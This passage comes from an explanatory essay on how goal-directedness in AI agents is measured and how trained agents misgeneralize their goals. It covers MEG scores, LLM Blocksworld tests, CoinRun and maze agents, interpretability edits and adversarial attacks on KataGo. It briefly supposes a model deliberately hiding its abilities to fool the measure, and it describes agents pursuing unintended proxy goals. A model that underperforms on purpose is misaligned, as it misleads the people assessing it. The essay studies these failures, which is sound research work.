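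A score therefore depends on the situations in the test and on the goal we are checking. If we don't know which goal to check, we can take the highest score over a set of goals, but the result then depends on which goals the set includes. Policy B would score 1 bit if the set included the goal tailored to its rule. If the set includes every possible goal about the agent's own actions, every policy that never acts at random gets the maximum, for the same reason that Shah's construction works. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring goals about other things, such as where the agent ends up. An agent that strongly pursues a goal nobody thought to include will still get a low score. They advise treating the score as evidence of goal-directedness and warn that failing to find such evidence doesn't show that an agent has no goals.

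The choice of goal affected the score in one of their own experiments. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it off course. They enlarged the goal region and, at each size, scored a policy that was optimal for the actual reward. The score for that reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. When they instead used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so "reach these squares" predicted its path better than "reach the goal region". With the larger regions, the policy therefore scored highest for a narrower goal than the one the reward specified.

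### Sampling policies

A third measure starts from the way a policy might have come about. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. One draws uniformly from all possible policies. The other first draws a random reward function and then takes a policy that is close to optimal for it. The score of a policy π₀ is the ratio of its probabilities under the two methods:

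$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random reward, then optimise})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random policy})}$$

A score above 1 means that the policy is more likely to come from optimising for some goal than from pure chance. Another version uses sparse reward functions, which give almost no reward except in a few places. Doing well on these should require looking further ahead.

We can compute the score exactly in a world with two cells, left and right, where an agent can stay or move at each step. There are four deterministic policies, each with a probability of 1/4 under uniform sampling. If we assign each cell a random reward for being in it, the best policy is to go to the cell with the higher reward and stay there. This gives two policies, one for each cell, and each has a probability of 1/2 and therefore a score of 2. The other two policies, staying wherever one starts and moving back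 and forth forever, are never optimal and score 0.

The policy that goes right and stays there is a small version of policy A, and it gets the highest possible score. A guard that patrols between the two cells scores 0, even if patrolling is its goal. As with MEG, the result depends on which goals we allow. If the random rewards were attached to moves instead of cells, patrolling would be the best policy for some of them, and the guard's score would rise above 0.

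Larger worlds have too many policies to list, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. If it gives a policy an 80 per cent chance of having come from optimisation, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. They tried this on 10,000 small random worlds with ten states and four actions each, in which the agent could always stay where it was. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed put. Policies with high scores stayed put less often and could reach more states.

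That clue is only rough. If one action in each state keeps the agent there, a random policy has a 0.75¹⁰ chance, or about 6 per cent, of never staying put in any of the ten states. The classifier would tend to misclassify such a policy as optimised.

Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (roughly, every word) of the text, and others from only one or ten randomly chosen tokens per example. They trained a classifier to tell these copies apart by their internal activations. When they tested it on copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems, it still ranked them correctly by how many tokens per example they had learned from. This is evidence that sparse training leaves a recognisable trace, but it is weak evidence about goals, because learning to predict one token instead of all of them doesn't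 require a model to plan further ahead.

### Language models and their own abilities

All three measures mix up goals and abilities. An agent that tries hard but has little skill gets a low MEG score, because its choices look partly random. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result on a task with the result that its own abilities should allow:

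$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than acting at random. A weak model can therefore score 1 and still do the task badly.

The tasks take place in Blocksworld, a simple simulated world of toy blocks, which the models act in by writing commands. Each task has three, four or five blocks, with heights between 5 and 10 centimetres. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height. There are four main tasks:

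- Information Gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, without knowing their heights.
- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Plan and Execute: solve the same problem and also build the towers, although a fifth of the actions go wrong at random and a passage from Wikipedia sometimes appears as a distraction.
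- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights.

To estimate what full use of a model's abilities would achieve, the experimenters test each ability separately. For the task of building the tallest tower, they ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, repeat this many times and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size but always stacks the two blocks with the highest estimated heights.

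With five blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the tallest pair averages 17.5. Suppose a model measures single blocks well enough that it could average 17.4, but it averages only 16.8. Its score is (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures blocks less accurately, and could average only 16.2, scores 1 if it reaches that average.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Both appeared to fall slightly short of a perfect score of 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the gap was within the margin of error. Most of the other models fell clearly short. Several models made full use of their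 abilities on Cognitive Effort, but a perfect score on one task didn't guarantee one on the others.

The goal-directedness scores differed from task performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high scores because they built towers about as well within it as they did separately. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers when that was the whole task, but no better than the rest when they also had to plan, so they scored lower.

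The models often lost points by measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and started building anyway. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, the maximum block height.

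Long conversations don't seem to explain the whole drop. When the experimenters led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the full task. Encouragement helped Gemini 2.0 Flash a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

A model can get a high goal-directedness score by making little effort on every task. If it measures each block only once, even when measuring is the whole task, the experimenters will underestimate its ability, and its careless work on the tower will look like the best it can do. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less motivation than long ones, which is plausible but could fail for a model that is more motivated by the larger task or deliberately hides its abilities.

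Policy A benefits from the same weakness. If we test its separate abilities by putting a coin on its left, it walks right. We would conclude that it can't go left, so its failure to reach such coins in the main test wouldn't count against it.

The measure also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model trained to keep its answers short may take fewer measurements because it is pursuing brevity. Its low score would show that it pursues the stated goal weakly, but not how strongly it pursues other goals. This limits what the study can contribute to the dispute about goals and heuristics, since goal misgeneralization involves goals that nobody stated. The study also left out reasoning models, which kept making up the simulated world's responses, and the eight models it tested are now several generations old.

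### Is there anything objective to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples target MEG. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that is looking for some behaves no differently from one wandering at random. This isn't much of a problem for MEG. It gives both mice a score of 0, which is sensible if the score measures evidence, because nothing either mouse does in a maze without cheese could tell us whether it wants cheese.

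Their argument about precision is more serious. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, anything yellow, or relief from hunger. Each of these goals fits what it did. We can replace the cheese with something else yellow and see what the mouse does, but there will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested. The cliff experiment had this problem even with only a few goal squares.

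They also describe two mice competing for the same cheese, each watching the other. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the known methods for solving such problems become exponentially slower as the number of possible decisions grows. This limit matters in practice because many AI systems will deal with people and with each other, though a quantity can be well defined even when computing it would take too long.

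Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. This classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can carry out the same goal in too many different ways for anyone to read it from their weights, but the experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. Raw weights are hard to compare because many networks behave the same when their internal units are reordered, and activations might have been easier to read.

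Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They argue that something is an agent only relative to a "reference frame", which consists of four choices: where the system ends and its environment begins, which variables to use to explain what causes its actions, what counts as seriously pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20", and only a further principle can rule that goal out. Similarly, Policy C can be described as adapting to the position of the coin or as a fixed function that always gives the same answer for the same layout.

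Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later work. MacDermott and colleagues give a concrete case that supports it, in which an earlier algorithm for finding agents in causal models detects an agent in one description of the mouse and cheese but not in another, essentially equivalent description.

If both papers are right, we would have to stop saying that a model is 70 per cent goal-directed without specifying what the figure is relative to. We could still say that policy A scores 1 bit for the goal of reaching the right end when the coin is equally often on each side and the only choices are left and right. Anyone who checks this will get the same answer. Speed is also relative. A passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and moving quickly relative to the track, and both statements are objective once the frame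 of reference is specified.

If we know how fast the train is going, we can convert one of the passenger's speeds into the other, but nobody has a similar rule for goal-directedness. Policy A and a policy that chooses at random both score 0 for the coin, but for the right end Policy A scores 1 bit and the random one scores 0. A score is therefore meaningful only with its frame, and two scores are comparable only if they share a frame.

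We can also choose between frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, as Abel and colleagues suggest. This is Dennett's answer to the problem of the lectern. If an observer concludes from one set of situations that an agent wants coins, and this correctly predicts what the agent does in a different set, the success doesn't depend on the observer's taste. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful, provided that people state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

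### One number or a profile

When people call a system goal-directed, they usually expect it to keep pursuing the goal in new situations, find other ways to reach it when the usual way fails, take distant consequences into account, and make consistent choices. An agent can do some of these things without doing the others.

Breadth is the range of situations in which an agent pursues the same goal. We can estimate it from the share of test situations, such as the 20 coin positions, in which the goal predicts what the agent does.

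Flexibility concerns the means of reaching a goal. Policy A heads for the right end wherever the coin is, so it has breadth for that goal, but the wall test shows it lacks flexibility.

An agent's horizon is how far ahead consequences can lie and still affect its choices. A thermostat makes up for open windows and cold nights but responds only to the present temperature, so it won't start heating in the afternoon to prepare for a cold night. A single MEG score doesn't show an agent's horizon. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome. An agent with plans for next week will therefore also score well for tomorrow, and so may an agent that cares only about tomorrow. To distinguish them, we could offer each a choice that makes tomorrow worse and next week better.

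Consistency is the extent to which one ranking of outcomes fits all of an agent's choices. The agent that fetches coins in red rooms and keys in blue ones may be flexible and plan far ahead in both kinds of room, but no ranking of coins and keys fits all its behaviour. The agent that paid to trade drinks in a circle was inconsistent even within one kind of situation.

An average would hide these differences. Suppose we score each property from 0 to 1. An agent with full breadth and consistency but no flexibility or horizon averages 0.5, and so does an agent with full flexibility and horizon but no breadth or consistency. The first resembles policy A. The second can plan well towards a distant target, but its target changes with the situation. Their shared score wouldn't help us predict what either agent will do when we move its target or block its path.

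All of these have to be measured separately from skill, because a poor chess player may want to win as much as a champion does. Everitt and colleagues' method could in principle adjust each part of the profile for the agent's abilities.

A single number would still be enough if the properties rose and fell together in practice. Everitt and colleagues found some evidence for this, since their models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, that order also roughly matched how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling. But all these tests involved stacking or measuring blocks, and none changed the goal or offered a choice between near and distant rewards. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before anyone relies on the measure. Until such tests show that the properties rise and fall together,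 a profile is safer, and each entry should name the goal and situations it was measured on.

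## How trained agents behave when the proxy and the intended goal come apart

When an agent's proxy and its intended goal require different actions, the agent may lose its skills or may skilfully pursue the proxy. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate skilful pursuit of a proxy in deep reinforcement learning. They modified games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with automatically generated levels, and trained networks to play from screen pixels. A network usually trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves.

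### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. At test, the experimenters put it at a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Networks trained from different random initial weights did the same.

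This looks like competent pursuit of the wrong thing, but the test doesn't show whether the agent learned to reach the wall or just to keep moving right. To find out, the experimenters made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The algorithm that trained the agent also trained a "critic", which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect and guides changes to the policy. The critic learned a different proxy from the policy's. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent went through. An agent seeking the highest estimate would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The policy and the critic shared the layers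 that process the image, so training produced two conflicting proxies in a single network.

"Move right" is an odd goal because it has no end point. The CoinRun agent is more flexible than policy A, which stops at the first wall, but its training included the same kinds of obstacles. Its behaviour is consistent both with a goal of getting as far right as possible and with a rule for moving right combined with skills for getting past obstacles.

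The agent was also slightly drawn to the coin. An agent that couldn't see the coin would still sometimes run into it by accident, and Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such an agent would miss it. The real agent missed the coin less often, even when it had trained only with the coin at the right-hand end.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in 2 per cent of levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin during testing, and larger shares had a larger effect. A small difference in reward was enough to change what the agents pursued. With a reward of 10 per coin, an agent in the 2 per cent condition that ignored every randomly placed coin would lose at most 0.2 per episode on average.

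### Mazes, keys and chests

In the cheese maze, a similar experiment with a different proxy, the agent was a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner of the maze. When the cheese was in a random place at test, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

In further versions, the experimenters placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, and made the region larger from one agent to the next. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but agents still relied on its usual location unless the region was quite large. A proxy can therefore persist through training even when it no longer predicts reward perfectly. One likely reason is that going to the corner still takes the mouse most of the way to the cheese. In CoinRun, by contrast, a randomly placed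 coin can be far from the end of the level, which may be why just a few randomly placed coins had such a large effect.

In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. At test, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line lay on the way to the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so this counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines.

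In the keys-and-chests game, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses one key to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test mazes reversed that ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agent took detours to collect every key before it opened the last chest, and it earned much less reward than in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it encountered them more often than rewards.

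The top right corner of the screen also shows the keys the agent already holds. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these pictures of keys instead of opening the remaining chests. This is hard to explain if its goal was to own as many keys as possible, because it already owned these. A rule for steering towards anything that looks like a key, similar to the housefly's rule for small moving patches, explains it better.

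Langosco and colleagues judged the trained agents to be competent and goal-directed mainly by watching them. They tested their statistical definition on paths they had scripted in a 20-by-20 grid. A path to the goal's old location had a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from an agent, compared with about 7 per cent for a path that began with random wandering. The definition therefore separates clear cases, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

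### Choices between two objects

An agent that prefers a yellow gem to a red line might have stable preferences, or its choice between each new pair of objects might be unrelated to its other choices. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a much larger test of which is true.

Brown and Young trained agents in mazes of 8 by 8 cells, with a new maze for every episode. Reaching the goal object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of -0.1. The goal was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, which makes 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on a different red or black object. This gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained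 another 190 agents, for a total of 298, in mazes that also contained a distractor in at least one stage. The distractor was an object that gave no reward.

In the tests, every maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. For each pair, they ran every agent in 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. The 108 agents trained without distractors had never seen two objects together, so their training did not directly constrain these choices.

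To measure coherence, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Chess ratings work in the same way. If A scores 1 point more than B, and B 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over B and B over C 73 per cent of the time, and A over C 88 per cent of the time. No scores can describe circular preferences like those of the agent that traded drinks.

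They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object an agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Guessing would be correct for half. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, and 24 numbers per agent captured most of their preferences.

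However, agents often failed to reach either object. Brown and Young set the score for reaching neither to zero, and the average object scored below zero, so agents typically didn't pursue most objects. An agent can thus rank objects consistently and still fail to pursue most of them. Agents that had trained on more colours and shapes pursued more objects. The scores don't show whether an agent that reached nothing was stuck, wandering or avoiding both objects.

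### Which features mattered

To find out which features the preferences depended on, Brown and Young averaged an agent's scores over all objects with a given colour or shape. They call a feature more salient if it had a stronger effect on the agent's preferences. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross was the most salient feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had little preference for diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' agent, which chose the yellow gem over the red line, also chose by colour. So we can't assume that a network will always learn the shape or always learn the colour.

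Preferences learned early in training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although it had also learned to favour crosses. The same pattern held across the agents trained in two stages.

If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left it with only a weak preference for the new feature. Suppose an agent has learned to go to red objects and its new goal is a red cross. It already walks to the red cross and collects the reward, so there is little pressure to learn about crosses. Some agents' rewards didn't drop when the goal changed, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking".

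### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict each agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, called latent variables, and simulates how training would change them. In the model, an object's value is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

Here w contains the ten latent variables. The vector φ has an entry for each of the four colours and six shapes, with 1s for the object's colour and shape and 0s elsewhere. The matrix S represents salience and how much training on one feature affects the value of others. The model's probability of reaching an object alone in the maze is e^v/(1 + e^v).

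The simulated training raises the probability of reaching the goal, but also adds a bonus, weighted by τ, for unpredictable behaviour. With no distractor, learning stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. All 298 agents share 57 fitted numbers: τ, the starting value of the latent variables and the 55 entries of S that can be nonzero. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the goal's value ends at 1.43 and the model reaches the goal 81 per cent of the time.

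A stage of training can be pictured as a projection. The ten latent variables are the coordinates of a point, and the points that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a flat surface. Training moves the point to the surface by the shortest route:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi$$

For example, suppose an agent starts with all latent variables at zero and trains on a red cross. The numerator is 1.43, because the red cross has no value yet. With the fitted S, the denominator is 12.57. After the step, crosses have a value of 0.97 and red has a value of 0.47, which add up to the required 1.43 apart from rounding error. Blue has fallen to −0.07 and rings to −0.11, although neither appeared in training.

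If we put this agent in a maze with a blue cross (value 0.90) and a red ring (value 0.35), the model predicts that the agent will reach the cross in 50 per cent of episodes, the ring in 29 per cent and neither in 21 per cent.

Projection also explains why early values persist, because the shortest route leaves anything unrelated to the new goal unchanged. The table shows this in a simple case, where every feature is equally salient and none affects another. It gives the values after an agent trains on a red cross and then on either a red ring or a blue ring.

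| Training | Red | Cross | Blue | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then blue ring | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

When the second goal is a red ring, being red already gives it half the value it needs. Training adds the other half, split between red and ring. The agent ends up valuing crosses twice as much as rings, though it trained on a ring more recently. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order would reverse this preference. If the second goal is a blue ring, the order makes no difference. Brown and Young found the same pattern in the real agents, whose preferences depended strongly on training order only when the goals shared a feature.

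The table compares the full model with a version that used only the last stage of training and another that ignored the order of the stages. It gives the average error of each model's predictions, measured by how far they diverge from the observed frequencies.

| Model | Error on training histories left out of the fit | Error on two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
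| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| All stages, order ignored | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |

In these mazes, ignoring the first stage of training makes the predictions much worse. Ignoring the order of the stages hardly matters, except when the model has to extrapolate from one-stage agents to two-stage ones. Both results bear on the claim by shard theorists that values depend strongly on the path of training.

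The results come from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they can't say how much an agent's preferences depend on chance, though the number of similar training histories partly makes up for this. They think the importance of shape reflects the type of image-processing network they used, and that much longer training might make both salience and early values matter less.

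### One ranking, or a sum of attractions?

The experiment gives some support to describing trained agents as pursuing goals. Each agent has close to a single ranking of objects, including ones it had never seen, and it can find its way to them through new mazes. The ranking predicts which of two objects the agent will choose more often.

The same ranking also fits shard theorists' account. In this account, an agent's score for a red cross is roughly its attraction to red plus its attraction to crosses, and these attractions grew because they led to reward. Brown and Young tested such sums by fitting them to each agent's preferences. Adding a value for the object's colour to a value for its shape achieved 88 per cent of the improvement over random guessing that came from giving every object its own score. Individual scores have an advantage because there are more of them to fit, so the sums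 may be closer to the truth than this figure suggests.

If an agent adds up fixed attractions, its choices will fit a single ranking, whether or not it compares outcomes. Rankings and sums of attractions are therefore compatible explanations here, and coherent preferences of this kind are weak evidence for anything like the planning that Ngo and colleagues have in mind.

The agents' choices may also depend on context more than the scores show. Every test took place in the same kind of maze, so an agent that went for crosses in these mazes and rings somewhere else would still have passed. Each result is also an average over 100 mazes. If an agent went for a cross when there was one within five cells and otherwise for anything red, its average choices could fit a single ranking, even though its choice in a particular maze would depend on the layout, as policy B's does.

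The experiment shows that attractions formed by reward can be orderly enough to predict. Critics complained that shard theory could explain any result after the fact, but Brown and Young, drawing on theories of animal conditioning, made numerical predictions from training histories alone and were mostly right. Their success depended on knowing the relevant features in advance, and nobody has a list of ten features that would play the same role for a language model.

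### A policy that follows the wall

Other agents fail without pursuing any particular goal. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained a policy as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. People can read the policy's rule directly from the tree instead of guessing it from behaviour.

The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal that was always in the top right corner, while avoiding lava that never moved. The decision tree solved this task almost as well as an ordinary neural network, with an average reward of 0.94 against 0.95. The agent could see only the 3 by 3 cells around it. The tree's rules kept an empty space on the agent's left, which made it follow the wall, and stopped it from stepping into lava. It had no rule for getting around lava. When Marton moved the goal and the lava to random places, the agent got stuck,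 as did agents with neural-network policies. After retraining on random layouts, the tree could recognise the goal and solve the new tasks.

Marton calls this goal misgeneralization, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition it is capability misgeneralization, because an agent that gets stuck is not acting capably. The case still shows how a policy can earn nearly full reward without having the intended goal or a substitute for it. An observer who saw only the training runs could easily have said the agent was heading for the top right corner.

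The difference in training probably explains why this agent got stuck and the CoinRun agent didn't. Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralization only if training is varied enough to produce robust skills, since agents otherwise tend to memorise simple sequences of actions. Marton's agent trained on a single layout, where it only needed to follow a wall. The CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 levels in which the obstacles varied but the coin's position didn't. It learned general skills for moving around from the varied obstacles, but not what to move towards.

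### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Even an agent that plans can fail after varied training. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates its chance of winning. A search procedure written by programmers uses the network to explore possible continuations. KataGo therefore pursues a goal in the strong sense, by comparing predicted outcomes. It learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself.

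Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used only 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then let KataGo pass only when passing couldn't affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

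A second attacker, trained against the modified program, found a different trick. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. This attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when the original KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to play much better than the best humans. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs.

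KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. Its search still aimed at winning but relied on misjudgements of the position. More search reduced the problem without removing it. KataGo remained superhuman in ordinary games, so this was not a general loss of skill. The mixture claim predicts this kind of failure, because even an explicit planner may depend on learned rules of thumb that fail in unusual situations.

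KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this blind spot before. The second attacker needed about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's training. The result shows that good performance in millions of games can hide a serious weakness. Because the weakness was so hard to find, though, the result isn't evidence that capable agents often break down when circumstances change by chance. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would almost certainly let a human professional beat any opponent.

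KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. The attacker then won none of 50 games against a new version that examined 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker used a slightly different form of the trick to win 47 per cent of 400 games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move.

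Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tried three broader defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of them stopped the known attacks, but none stopped new attackers trained to beat them. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes some of the new attacks as qualitatively different from the old ones.

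These failures suggest that KataGo never learned a fully general way to tell whether a group of stones is safe, and that each defence covers only some of the cases it gets wrong. Win rates alone can't confirm this, but Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently, and training against the attack changed those same channels. The weakness seems to involve a small part of how the network evaluates positions, and the system otherwise plays to win.

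## What is found inside trained agents

An agent that heads for an object might be working out a route to a target it represents internally, or it might be following rules tied to particular situations. Researchers try to tell these apart by examining the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an input. They can also change some activations and see whether the agent acts differently.

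### The maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) believed they were the first to locate a representation of a goal inside a trained policy network. Turner took up this study after his theoretical work on shards. The network was one of Langosco and colleagues' mouse agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of each maze. It has 3.5 million weights and takes an image of the maze as input.

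The experimenters first looked for patterns in the agent's behaviour by running it in 10,000 random mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. They kept the 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three features of the maze was right 82.4 per cent of the time, making about 38 per cent fewer errors. The features were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, and the distance from the point where the routes diverged to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as any of these distances increased.

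The third feature is surprising because walls make the straight-line distance irrelevant to how long the walk takes, so an efficient planner would count only the steps. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers the network to pursue it, much as a shard theorist would expect. But the evidence for this is fairly thin. Without the third feature, the model is still right 81.7 per cent of the time. Across 13 networks trained with regions of different sizes, three showed no such effect and one showed the reverse. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters much more, and it had the same effect in all 13.

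About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. Each position in a channel corresponds to a part of the maze. The experimenters identified by eye 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they ran the network on a second maze, copied the values of the 11 channels, and pasted them into its run on the first maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, this changed the agent's most likely action where the routes split in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice largely through the cheese's location, though something else in them also affects it.

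A broader version of the test gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, pasting in the channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26 per cent when the second maze's cheese was in a random place, and by 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues concede that this is weaker than they expected, but note that an average over all squares can hide large changes at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

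### Editing the target

One experiment changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting a point in channel 55, one of the 11, to +5.5. Without retraining, the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It still found its way through the corridors, so the edit had changed its destination without destroying its ability to navigate.

To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how likely the edited agent was to take each step of the direct route to the target. For a route of t steps, the score is

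$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where π(a_i | s_i) is the probability of the correct action at step i. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These scores sound higher than they are. If an agent takes each correct step with a probability of 0.647, it has only a 1.3 per cent chance of completing a ten-step route without a wrong move, and at 0.695 the chance is still only 2.6 per cent.

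Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, which suggests the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that the experimenters didn't find. The edits also worked less well the further the target was from the agent's usual path to the top right corner.

This partial success is the clearest known case of something between a rule and a goal. The network represents a location that its navigation skills can use, but how strongly that location affects the agent depends on the layout. If the network had what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot", the agent would have gone to any location the experimenters wrote into it, whereas with only separate rules linking views of the maze to steps, changing a single number should not have sent it along a whole route to a new place. Policy B in the corridor is a crude version of this in-between case, since it uses the coin's position only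 when the coin is within three cells.

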